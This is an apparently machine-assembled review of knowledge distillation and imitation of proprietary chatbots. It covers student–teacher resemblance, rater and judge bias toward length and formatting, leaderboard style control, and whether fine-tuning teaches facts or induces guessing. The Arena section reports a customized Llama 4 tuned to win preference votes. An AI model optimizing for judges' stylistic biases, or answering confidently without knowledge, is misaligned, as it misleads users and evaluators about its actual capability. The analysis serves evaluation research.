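| Qwen | RoBERTa | 58.4% | 55.3% |
| Llama | DistilBERT | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| Llama | RoBERTa | 65.7% | 49.9% |

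The DistilBERT classifiers could still tell student from teacher. RoBERTa fell to chance on Llama and may have done so on Qwen, where its results varied between runs. Hasan also had a separate language model compare the Qwen answers. Counting only cases where swapping the order did not change its choice, it identified the teacher 65.8% of the time before training and 58.1% after. Prompts about style and format were among those where it did best, so even layout had not transferred completely. DistilBERT and RoBERTa are small and old by current standards, and a stronger classifier would probably find more differences.

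### Resemblance without a known teacher

Outsiders usually don't know what a commercial model was trained on, so some researchers have tried to infer it from resemblance. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used two tests in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. In the test for identity leakage, they asked models about their makers in ways meant to get past the trained self-description, then counted answers that contradicted the facts. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most such answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none.

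Leakage is weak evidence for or against imitation. The web contains a lot of ChatGPT's output, so a model can absorb "I am ChatGPT" during pretraining, and models also invent makers for products that don't exist. Microsoft's Phi-4 relied heavily on GPT-generated training data but did not have the highest leakage score. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers cleaned up the identity data. Ordinary post-training can also lower leakage. On one of Lee and colleagues' scores, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 fell from 0.208 as a base model to 0.001 as an assistant.

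Their second test had a language model rate the similarity of two models' answers from 1 to 5, with separate scores out of 2 for style, logic and content. To validate it, they fine-tuned a Qwen assistant on the evaluation data. Even after this training, its answers to a set of difficult user requests resembled GPT-4o's more in style than in content. It scored 1.62 for style and 1.13 for content after one pass through the data, and 1.85 and 1.49 after three.

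Their results on reasoning models are less clear. DeepSeek trained a series of smaller models on the output of its reasoning model R1. On maths problems, the most similar of these scored only 3.78 against R1, and it matched R1's content (1.69) better than its style (1.19). Yet R1 scored 4.68 against OpenAI's o1-preview. R1 was therefore closer to another company's model than the smaller models were to R1, so similarity on these problems is not a reliable sign that one model was trained on another's output. Two correct solutions to a maths problem will share much of their content however the models were trained.

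*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that confusion in a study of agents that use software tools to handle customer-service requests. It separates the tools that every successful model used from those that only some used. For example, an agent must call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, but it doesn't have to look up the booking first. Optional steps can vary while the task still succeeds, so they count as style, which extends the definition from words to actions. Counting the mandatory tools as well would have inflated the similarity between models from different companies by 12 points on average.

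Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6% of optional tool choices when both used their reasoning modes, compared with 81.0% for Anthropic's own Opus 4.1. This resemblance doesn't establish how Kimi-K2 acquired the habits. Such habits can be easy to change. In a small test on 14 tasks, agreement between GPT-5 and Claude rose from 0.21 to 0.76 when both ran in a framework with more explicit instructions.

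The same group ran a controlled experiment with a known teacher. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 of Claude's task records and measured how closely it resembled Claude, and also how closely it resembled DeepSeek R1, whose output it had not been trained on.

| Resemblance | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, to Claude | 0.59 | 0.72 | +0.13 |
| Tool use, to R1 | 0.64 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
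| Wording and response patterns, to Claude | 2.03 | 3.39 | +1.36 |
| Wording and response patterns, to R1 | 2.00 | 2.81 | +0.81 |

The student's verbal resemblance to R1, which was not its teacher, rose 60% as much as its resemblance to its teacher. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a general improvement in fluency, which could also explain some of the movement towards ChatGPT in the Berkeley table.

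### Resembling a teacher and gaining ability from it

Resemblance is how closely a student model matches its teacher, while a gain in ability means the student gets more correct results after training than before. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) calls resemblance "fidelity" and performance on unseen data "generalisation". In one of its experiments, an image classifier learned from a teacher with the same architecture. Adding artificial images to the training set brought the student's predictions closer to the teacher's, but the student's test accuracy fell. Fidelity and accuracy tended to rise together when the teacher was substantially more accurate than the student.

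In language models, too, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between how closely students agreed with their teachers and how well they performed. Agreement and performance can differ because a student can improve by solving problems in its own way, or become more like its teacher by copying the teacher's mistakes.

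Resemblance can also come from habits that the student already had. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probabilities that the teacher, the original student and the trained student assign to each step in a reasoning trace. It attributes a step to the teacher if the step was much more likely under the teacher than under the original student. Other steps were already likely under both models, and training either made them more likely or left their probability about the same. Even a step attributed to the teacher may be one that the original student could already produce, but rarely did.

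How much resemblance guarantees depends on what the student matches. Suppose the teacher answers a share $a$ of questions correctly and the student gives the same final answer on a share $f$. The student is right whenever the teacher is right and the two agree, so

$$\text{student's accuracy} \geq a + f - 1$$

If a teacher is right 90% of the time, a student that agrees with 95% of its answers must be at least 85% accurate, but one that agrees with 60% could be as low as 50%. Matching the teacher's layout sets no minimum accuracy, because a student can write a list every time ChatGPT does and fill it with errors.

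## Why raters scored the imitations highly

The mistaken answer about actor-critic methods looks convincing to anyone who hasn't studied them. Gudibande and colleagues argue that the crowd workers in their rating study often missed such errors because the imitation models wrote like ChatGPT. The ratings fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler explanation that many of the imitation models' answers really were about as good as ChatGPT's.

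### The rating study

The team recruited 71 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them roughly $15 an hour. Workers had to live in an English-speaking country and have an approval rating of at least 95%. For each of 255 prompts held out from training, a worker saw one answer from ChatGPT and one from a student, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the better answer overall or marked the two as equal. Three workers rated each pair, and the team took the majority vote. The student's answer was rated equal to or better than ChatGPT's on about 70% of the prompts.

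The team also had GPT-4 judge answers to the same prompts. Its ratings followed the same trends as the workers', though it favored ChatGPT slightly more. This agreement only weakly supports the workers' ratings, since people and models may both favor confident, tidy answers.

The team removed coding prompts because crowd workers can't review them reliably. This was reasonable, since workers who can't test a program would have to judge it by its appearance. But the removal probably helped the imitation models. Code either works or fails, and coding was one of the areas where ChatGPT led by the most in tests by Wang, Ivison and colleagues. Without coding prompts, style could account for more of the difference between two answers.

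Ratings levelled off quickly as the imitation data grew. This is expected if the workers judged style, because the imitation models had picked up most of ChatGPT's style after 20 million tokens. It is also expected if they judged whether an answer did what the prompt asked, because base LLaMA often failed at that and a little fine-tuning fixes it. Small later improvements would have been hard to see in any case, because the margin of error for a 70% rating on 255 prompts is about six points either way.

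Ratings from both the workers and GPT-4 kept rising with the size of the base model. The ratings therefore reflected something that improves with size, although a larger model may also be better at copying style.

### What "equal or better" leaves open

The 70% figure adds ties to wins. Suppose a share $t$ of comparisons end in a tie and the two models are equally good. Each then wins half of the remaining comparisons, so the student's rating is

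$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

A rating of 70% means parity only if 40% of the comparisons were ties. Other shares of ties would give the same rating a very different meaning:

| Ties | Student wins | ChatGPT wins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 30% | Student clearly ahead |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | Level |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | ChatGPT clearly ahead |

A worker who chooses "equal" raises the student's rating, whether they compared the answers carefully, couldn't tell which was right, or didn't read both. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French government's site for comparing anonymous chatbots, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji found that people declared more ties than language models did, and so doubted how closely people, especially crowd workers,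 had read the answers.

### The case that style misled the workers

The argument in the Berkeley paper has four premises:

1. On tests with known answers, the students were far less accurate than ChatGPT.
2. They were also less accurate on the 255 prompts that the workers saw.
3. The workers lacked the knowledge or time to notice the errors.
4. The students' answers matched ChatGPT's in tone, length and layout.

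If all four premises hold, the high ratings reflect style. The benchmark results support the first premise, and the team's style measurements support the fourth. The second and third are conjectures. Gudibande and colleagues don't report fact-checking the rated answers or testing whether workers gave lower ratings to answers with known errors.

The second premise is the weaker of the two, because many ordinary requests leave little room for factual error. Almost half of the English, non-coding requests in the team's hand-sorted ShareGPT sample asked for a piece of writing. If the rated prompts were similar, a 13B student model could have written many thank-you letters and story outlines as well as ChatGPT did, and the workers would have been right to rate them equally.

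Later evidence shows that easy prompts can hide a difference in capability. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from users' choices during ordinary chats, most of which require no more than a high-school or undergraduate education. The report compares Claude models with and without extended thinking, which gives a model more computation before it answers. Thinking helped on the harder prompts but made little difference on the rest, and hard prompts were too rare to give the thinking versions an overall advantage.

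Wu and Aji tested the third premise more directly by planting flaws in machine-written answers and having crowd workers, experts and language models judge them. All the human groups ranked the correct answers highest, so they did notice quality. But judges preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The Berkeley explanation depends on this preference, since imitation models write long, fluent answers and get facts wrong.

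Both explanations are probably partly right. Workers could fairly rate two emails as equally good and still miss an error in an answer about reinforcement learning. How often each happened can't be determined from the Berkeley ratings alone, because an expert would need to list the errors in the same 255 pairs.

### A judge that chose wrong answers

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) measured accuracy and preference on the same questions. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 1,000 carefully chosen chat examples from LIMA, and another on 1,000 solutions to GSM8K's arithmetic problems. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers on the GSM8K test. The researchers repeated the experiment with SubQA, whose questions require combining two facts.

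| Test | Model | Accuracy | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Chat-tuned | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| GSM8K | Maths-tuned | 46.5% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | Chat-tuned | 21% | 20% |
| SubQA | SubQA-tuned | 36% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the maths-tuned model was right and the chat-tuned model wrong on at least 46.5 − 14.7 = 31.8% of the questions. The chat-tuned model won 84.4% of the comparisons. These two groups of questions must overlap by at least

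$$31.8 + 84.4 - 100 = 16.2\%$$

So on about one question in six or more, GPT-4o chose a wrong answer over a right one.

The chat-tuned model's true accuracy may be higher than 14.7%, because it never learned GSM8K's answer format and automatic scoring could have missed some of its correct answers. If its accuracy were about 31% or more, the overlap would no longer be certain. Even then, a judge that went mainly by correctness would be very unlikely to give the maths-tuned model only 0.24% of the wins.

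Format probably explains much of the result. The maths-tuned model learned to write a short sub-question, two asterisks, a one-line calculation, then four hash signs and a number. Beside a chatbot's explanation, that looks like an unfinished note. The SubQA-tuned model also wrote sub-questions, but it began with "Let's answer this step-by-step" and ended in an ordinary sentence. In that comparison, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model by almost three to one. The experiment shows that style can outweigh correctness when a model is the judge, even in school arithmetic, but not that it always does. It is not direct evidence about human raters, who might have checked the sums.

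*Style Outweighs Substance* found the same mismatch in a much larger collection of tests, where model judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

### How much length and layout count

Longer answers win more often with nearly every kind of judge. In Wu and Aji's experiment, experts showed the least preference for length and GPT-4 the most, though the instructions encouraged this preference by listing level of detail among the criteria. *Polyrating* (2024) puts the advantage of length at 41 rating points with human judges and 48 with model judges, enough to raise an even chance of winning to roughly 56%. The two kinds of judge differed more on other features, such as repetition, which lowered a model's rating by 4 points with human judges but raised it by 9 with model judges.

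Educated users also prefer longer answers. Among Scale AI's users, 89% of whom have a college degree, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the delay as a sign of deeper thought.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same NVIDIA base model. People at a language-modelling conference and online then compared the assistants without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that produced a winner. It won 57% of them when the two answers were similar in length, and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

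These figures don't measure bias alone, because longer answers are often better. They may cover points that shorter ones leave out. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) separated bias from quality by having five model judges compare answers in plain prose with the same content formatted in headings, lists and bold text. The score below is the share of choices for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

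| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for padded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

When Soumik cut one answer short, all five judges preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time. They detected missing content, but most also favoured formatting that added no content. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. That sample is very small, but it suggests that replacing crowd workers with a model can make the problem worse.

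### Correcting for style

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Its ranking treats each vote as a contest between two strengths, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) announced a version that adds the difference in style between the two answers:

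$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big), \qquad z = \text{normalised } \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $f$ is a feature such as length in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so adding 20 tokens matters much more for a 20-token answer than for a 500-token one. The website fits $\gamma$ and the strengths $\beta$ together from the votes, so $\beta$ should more closely reflect the substance of a model's answers.

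LMSYS controlled for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each formatting feature. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Model developers had found the same weakness. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 on LMArena's leaderboard, and it took second place, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. This version gave expressive, emoji-filled answers that the public release did not. LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted. That month, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the correction for style to emoji and emotional tone.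 The leaderboard has used style control by default since May 2025.

The correction changes rankings, but there is little evidence that it makes them better measures of capability. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,000 votes from the French site Compar:IA and compared its rankings with benchmark results before and after correction. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison. A correlation of 1 would mean that votes and benchmarks rank the models identically.

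| Votes and benchmark | Models | Uncorrected | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for length and other features too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compar:IA and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| Compar:IA and GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| RSI Arena and progress on 12 benchmarks | 10 | 0.73 | | 0.72 |

None of these differences is statistically clear, but none points towards an improvement. One likely reason is that better models also write fuller and better organised answers, so the correction removes some real quality along with the bias. LMSYS acknowledged this risk, citing step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and call for experiments that vary the formatting but not the content.

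The uncorrected correlations of about 0.7 also matter for the Berkeley dispute, because they show that human votes carry information about capability when models differ a lot. Votes are less reliable for tracking one model's progress. After their first round, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its model and three more days of training. Changes in the models' style-controlled ratings, measured against a common reference model, had no clear relation to changes in their benchmark scores (correlation −0.19). For the model with the largest rating gain, the typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Many of its earlier answers were probably too short to be useful, so part of that gain may be deserved.

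Style control would have done little to reveal the weaknesses of the Berkeley imitation models. The formula corrects for differences in style between two answers, and these models had learned to roughly match the length and layout of ChatGPT's answers. When $z$ is close to zero, so is the correction. It can stop a model from winning through extra length or bold text, but it doesn't account for false statements in an answer that looks like the correct one.

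### Harder prompts and better-informed raters

Gudibande and colleagues recommended using domain experts and much harder prompts. Arena has since adopted harder prompts. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it launched a ranking in November 2025 that uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, compared with about a third for its older category of hard prompts. Arena reports that these prompts separate the models more sharply, though this doesn't prove that the ranking is more accurate. The people who write these prompts may also be better judges of the answers, since visitors vote on their own questions.

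The evidence on expert raters is thinner. Wu and Aji's experts favoured longer answers, though less than the other judges did, and a rater with a degree may still not know the subject of a particular prompt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used crowd raters to test for preferences such as length and jargon, but its authors labelled the comparisons for vagueness themselves because the questions often required specialist knowledge. In one of its examples, most of the human raters chose an answer with a few specific technical claims, while preference models, which developers train to predict human choices, scored a list of broad claims higher.

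Better instructions can bring a model judge closer to human opinion. Soumik had model judges reason step by step, score each answer against a rubric, and repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order. On MT-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes by 11.5 points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. But these figures measure agreement with human preferences, so a judge could agree perfectly and still repeat the raters' mistakes.

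Arena now also collects evidence that doesn't depend on a vote. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents that draws on users' behaviour, such as whether they download a file or ask for another attempt. An error that users would miss when reading a chat answer may become obvious when they try to run a program or use a file.

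## Whether imitation can add factual knowledge

The false statements that raters overlooked may come partly from the imitation training itself. A proprietary teacher's answers contain many facts that the student never learned in pretraining, and training pushes the student to write as if it had. The Berkeley gains on Natural Questions probably came from facts that LLaMA had already learned, so they don't show whether copied text can add new facts to a model, or whether trying to add them makes the model less truthful.

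### The guessing argument

Gao (2021) described the problem in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, before ChatGPT existed. Behaviour cloning trains a model to reproduce an expert's actions, just as imitation trains it to reproduce a teacher's answers. In Gao's example, human experts have information that the model lacks, so the model can match their behaviour only by guessing that information and then acting as confidently as they did.

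John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this to factual questions in a 2023 talk that The Decoder summarised. Suppose a model is trained to answer "Solo" when asked for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. A model that knows the film learns to answer from memory, while one that doesn't learns to give a title without knowing it. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, as in the Alpaca recipe, would hallucinate (state false things as fact) more often for this reason.

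Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, pointed out that there are two ways a model can fit an example whose answer is new to it. It can memorise the answer, which is harmless but adds only one fact, or it can generalise, in which case it learns to make up answers.

Suppose the teacher model has the knowledge to answer 90 of 100 questions and outputs "I don't know" for the other 10. The student model has the knowledge to answer 60 of those 90.

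| Questions | Teacher's response | What the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that both know | Correct answer | Recalling a fact |
| 30 that only the teacher knows | Correct answer | A confident answer that the student can't support |
| 10 that neither knows | "I don't know" | Declining to answer |

Suppose the student can identify the 40 questions whose answers it doesn't know, but not which of those the teacher would decline. Its loss is lowest if it matches the teacher's frequencies, answering 30 of the 40 and declining the other 10. If one guess in five is right, then on 100 new questions of the same kind it will give 66 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, and decline 10. A student that declined whenever it didn't know would give 60 correct answers and no wrong ones. The guessing student would still score higher on a benchmark that counts only correct answers.

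Conversely, if the teacher declines a question that the student could answer correctly, imitation trains the student to decline it too.

Schulman and Goldberg both recommended reinforcement learning because penalizing wrong guesses can train a model to stop guessing. Gao saw the same advantage but warned that a model may exploit flaws in the scoring.

Some readers of Goldberg's post were unconvinced. One pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models hallucinated less after fine-tuning on example answers than after reinforcement learning. Another replied that this held only for the largest model. A third argued that fine-tuning all of a model's weights could store the new facts.

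### New facts at the expense of old ones

The first careful test is now mainly of historical interest, because it used a single model from 2023, Google's PaLM 2-S. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first checked which questions the model could already answer. They asked it each question with ten different sets of sample questions, took 17 answers each time, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested them on other questions.

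| Training facts | Length of training | Accuracy, all test questions | Accuracy, facts the model had reliably known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | Stopped at its best | 40.5% | 98.7% |
| Reliably known | 50 passes | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Unknown | Stopped at its best | 37.5% | 95.6% |
| Unknown | 50 passes | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Once it had learned them, it began to get other questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. A simple formula fitted the results across all the mixtures:

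$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. The harm also extended to types of question absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without grounds.

The model usually performed best after 5 to 10 passes through the data. At that point it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training mixtures made almost no difference to accuracy. The Berkeley student models were trained for only one pass. Unless the same facts recurred often in ChatGPT's answers, damage from learning unknown facts probably explains little of these models' poor performance.

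Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With half the training set relabelled this way, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, that is about 36 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 and 57 without the relabelling. This is the best support for the guessing argument, because whether the model said "I don't know" depended on whether its training data included that answer.

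In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage in newer Qwen and Llama models but found a different cause. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were new to the model, so if training on unfamiliar facts gives a model a general habit of guessing, both should do similar harm.

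New facts with realistic names reduced the model's accuracy on real places more than new facts with identifiers did. After training on 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names and by 2.1 with the identifiers. With a million facts, the drop was 39 points for the realistic names and never more than 4 for the identifiers. Names that were partly realistic fell in between. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts the model towards placing Milan in Greece.

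This is good evidence about why models forget, but it doesn't refute Schulman's prediction. Kaplan and colleagues tested questions that the model could answer before training, while Schulman was mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer. Both effects may occur in the same student model.

The interference is also avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of the same model. This cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. When they fine-tuned on 15,000 of Alpaca's training examples, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak without the penalty and 1.7 points below with it. The model's answers also won slightly more comparisons when it was trained with the penalty, so a student model can learn an assistant's style without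 losing much of its factual knowledge.

### Openings and style tokens

In another older study, *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of retraining Llama 2 models. Low-rank tuning, or LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, while full tuning changes all the original weights. The researchers used Alpaca's data, a medical dataset built in a similar way, and several other collections. For each token in a tuned model's answer, they checked how highly the base model ranked that token at the same position.

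After low-rank tuning, the model mostly chose the same tokens as the base model. The differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, so the tuning had mainly taught the model how to begin sentences. Increasing the data from 1,000 examples to as many as 326,000 didn't noticeably improve the answers. Full tuning changed the choice of words throughout, but made the answers less factual. On medical questions, a model with low-rank tuning on 1,000 general examples was rated above one with full tuning on 52,000 medical examples.

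Ghosh and colleagues often traced wrong words in the fully tuned models' answers to training examples about similar concepts. This is more consistent with the interference that Kaplan and colleagues later measured than with a general tendency to guess.

GPT-4 Turbo supplied many of the factuality ratings, and the finding covers only the public instruction data of the time. Meta's own chat versions of Llama 2 did better than any of the tuned models. Low-rank tuning can store facts, since later experiments used it to teach models arbitrary facts almost perfectly. It probably worked there because those experiments repeated a few facts many times, whereas most facts in a general instruction set appear once.

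### Training that does add facts

Raghavendra and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3 8B about events from after its training data ended. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, called the set Facts100, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each event. For one event, the direct question is which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The two-step question is who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus), and answering it requires combining the new fact with an old one.

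They trained two versions of the model on the direct questions, with responses that described the event and gave the answer. One was the base model, and the other had first been trained on multi-step questions that contained no recent news. For comparison, they tested models with the event description in the prompt.

| Model | Question | Before (%) | After training on the events (%) | Event in the prompt (%) |
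|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Direct | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Base | Two-step | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Practised | Direct | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Practised | Two-step | 27 | 55 | 71 |

The direct scores partly reflect memorisation, because the test repeated the training questions. The two-step questions were new, so the practised model's 28-point gain on them shows that fine-tuning on text had given it facts it could use. Having the event in the prompt raised the score by 44 points, so the gain from training was nearly two thirds as large. With only 100 questions, each score could be off by about 10 points, but a gain of 28 is too large to put down to chance.

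The form of the training text affected the scores. When the researchers trained the practised model for three passes on the event descriptions without any questions, it scored 34% on the direct questions, barely above where it started. Its two-step score rose to 39%.

Synthetic continued pretraining is meant to overcome this weakness by using more text. A developer has a strong model rewrite a small collection of documents into a much larger body of text that repeats the same facts in different wordings and combinations, then continues the student's pretraining on the result. With enough generated text, the student can recall facts from the documents without having the documents in its context. However, the strong model mainly adds variety to facts that the documents already contain. An imitator who wants the facts stored in a proprietary model has no such collection to start from and must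 first think of questions that would elicit them.

The student model probably has enough capacity to store new facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned all of the million invented facts, although each was very simple. An imitator is more likely to be limited by how many facts the teacher's answers contain and how often each one appears.

### Separating knowledge from skill

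To test facts and skill separately, Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, built an artificial task.

Their "facts" are tables of random digits. Each table gives one output digit for every pair of input digits, with no underlying rule, so a model can answer only by having memorised the entries. The skill is to combine several lookups in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the result just before it:

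$$((a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c) \circ_3 d$$

In a branching problem, the model must work out two results separately and then combine them:

$$(a \circ_1 b) \circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$$

Here $\circ_1$ means a lookup in table 1, and so on. The student started with 20 tables and could solve chains but almost no branching problems. Tang and Yang made three teachers by training this student further. The first learned five extra tables, the second learned to solve branching problems, and the third learned both. The fourth teacher was an unchanged copy of the student, included to show what distillation does when the teacher has no additional knowledge or skill.

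They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every position. The student then adjusts its own probabilities to match. Unlike ordinary imitation, this corrects the kinds of mistakes the student itself makes.

The results below are averages over four base models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts was right.

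| What the teacher added | Test | Accuracy after distillation | Solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tables | One step using a new table | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Five tables | Seven steps using new tables | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Branching problems | Branching problems of unseen shapes | 79.1% | 88.1% |

Students of the unchanged teacher scored 0.03% on the single steps and 0.7% on the branching problems. The skill therefore transferred well, even to arrangements that neither teacher nor student had trained on, but few of the facts transferred. Students of the teacher with both advantages showed the same pattern.

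Tang and Yang trace the difference to the direction in which the training measures the gap between the two models. If $q$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token and $p$ the student's, the two options are

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)} \quad \text{(forward)}, \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \quad \text{(reverse)}$$

Forward KL divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student that neglects the teacher's preferred answer. On-policy distillation normally uses reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's own probability. Suppose the teacher gives the right name a probability of 0.99, the student gives it 0.001, and both put the remaining probability on the same wrong name. The gradient raising the right name's score is 0.99 under forward KL and 0.011 under reverse KL, more than 80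 times smaller.

Switching the direction had a large effect on how many of the new facts the students learned:

| Text used for training | Direction | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | Reverse | 11.0% | 33.0% |
| Student's own | Forward | 54.1% | 94.1% |
| Teacher's | Forward | 54.1% | 93.0% |

On Qwen, the direction made almost no difference to the skill, which reached 76.8% with the reverse version and 76.4% with the forward one.

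The comparison shows convincingly that the direction matters, but the proposed mechanism may not fully explain why. A student that has no information about a table might give each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. If the teacher gives the right digit 0.991 and each of the others 0.001, the same calculation gives 0.89 for the forward version and 0.62 for the reverse one, a much smaller difference. The argument is stronger for facts whose answers a student would rarely produce, such as an obscure surname.

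Tang and Yang also ran a test with real facts and mathematics. They trained one teacher on 809 questions about events and information from 2026 and another on solutions to competition problems.

| Qwen3-4B | Facts from 2026 | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Teacher trained for that test | 84.6% | 43.8% |
| Student after learning from that teacher | 9.6% | 23.9% |

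The student learned none of the facts overall, even though distillation used the same questions as the test. The gain in mathematics is less certain, since it amounts to 13 more problems out of 201. Tang and Yang did not repeat this test with the forward version. They cite a contrary result by Shenfeld and colleagues, whose student models learned facts through on-policy distillation when the teacher was a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. The failure occurred with a common method and therefore may not apply to every form of on-policy distillation.

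### Why the stage of training matters

A student's existing knowledge also affects which facts it can gain. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, compared distillation at two stages. One set of students started from random weights, and another from a model that had trained on 4 trillion tokens and was entering mid-training. Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training and uses a smaller, carefully chosen set of text. All the students had about a billion parameters and saw the same mixture of data.

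This procedure differs from imitation because the teacher generated none of the training text. The students trained on ordinary documents, and their target was a blend of the actual next token and the teacher's probabilities for it. For students trained from scratch, a moderate amount of forward distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, it still improved reasoning, but every version left recall lower than in students trained without a teacher.

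With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and an equal blend, average accuracy on three tests of factual recall fell slightly, from 30.3% to 29.0%, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.4% to 57.8%. After all the models went through the same post-training, the difference in recall almost disappeared.

He and colleagues attribute the difference to the teacher's confidence. They sorted facts into five groups according to how widely the teacher spread its probability over possible answers. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts on which the teacher was most confident and only 5% of those on which it was least confident. Most of the facts the student had not learned were ones on which the teacher also had low confidence. For the least certain group, blending in the teacher's probabilities roughly halved how strongly training pushed the student towards the correct token.

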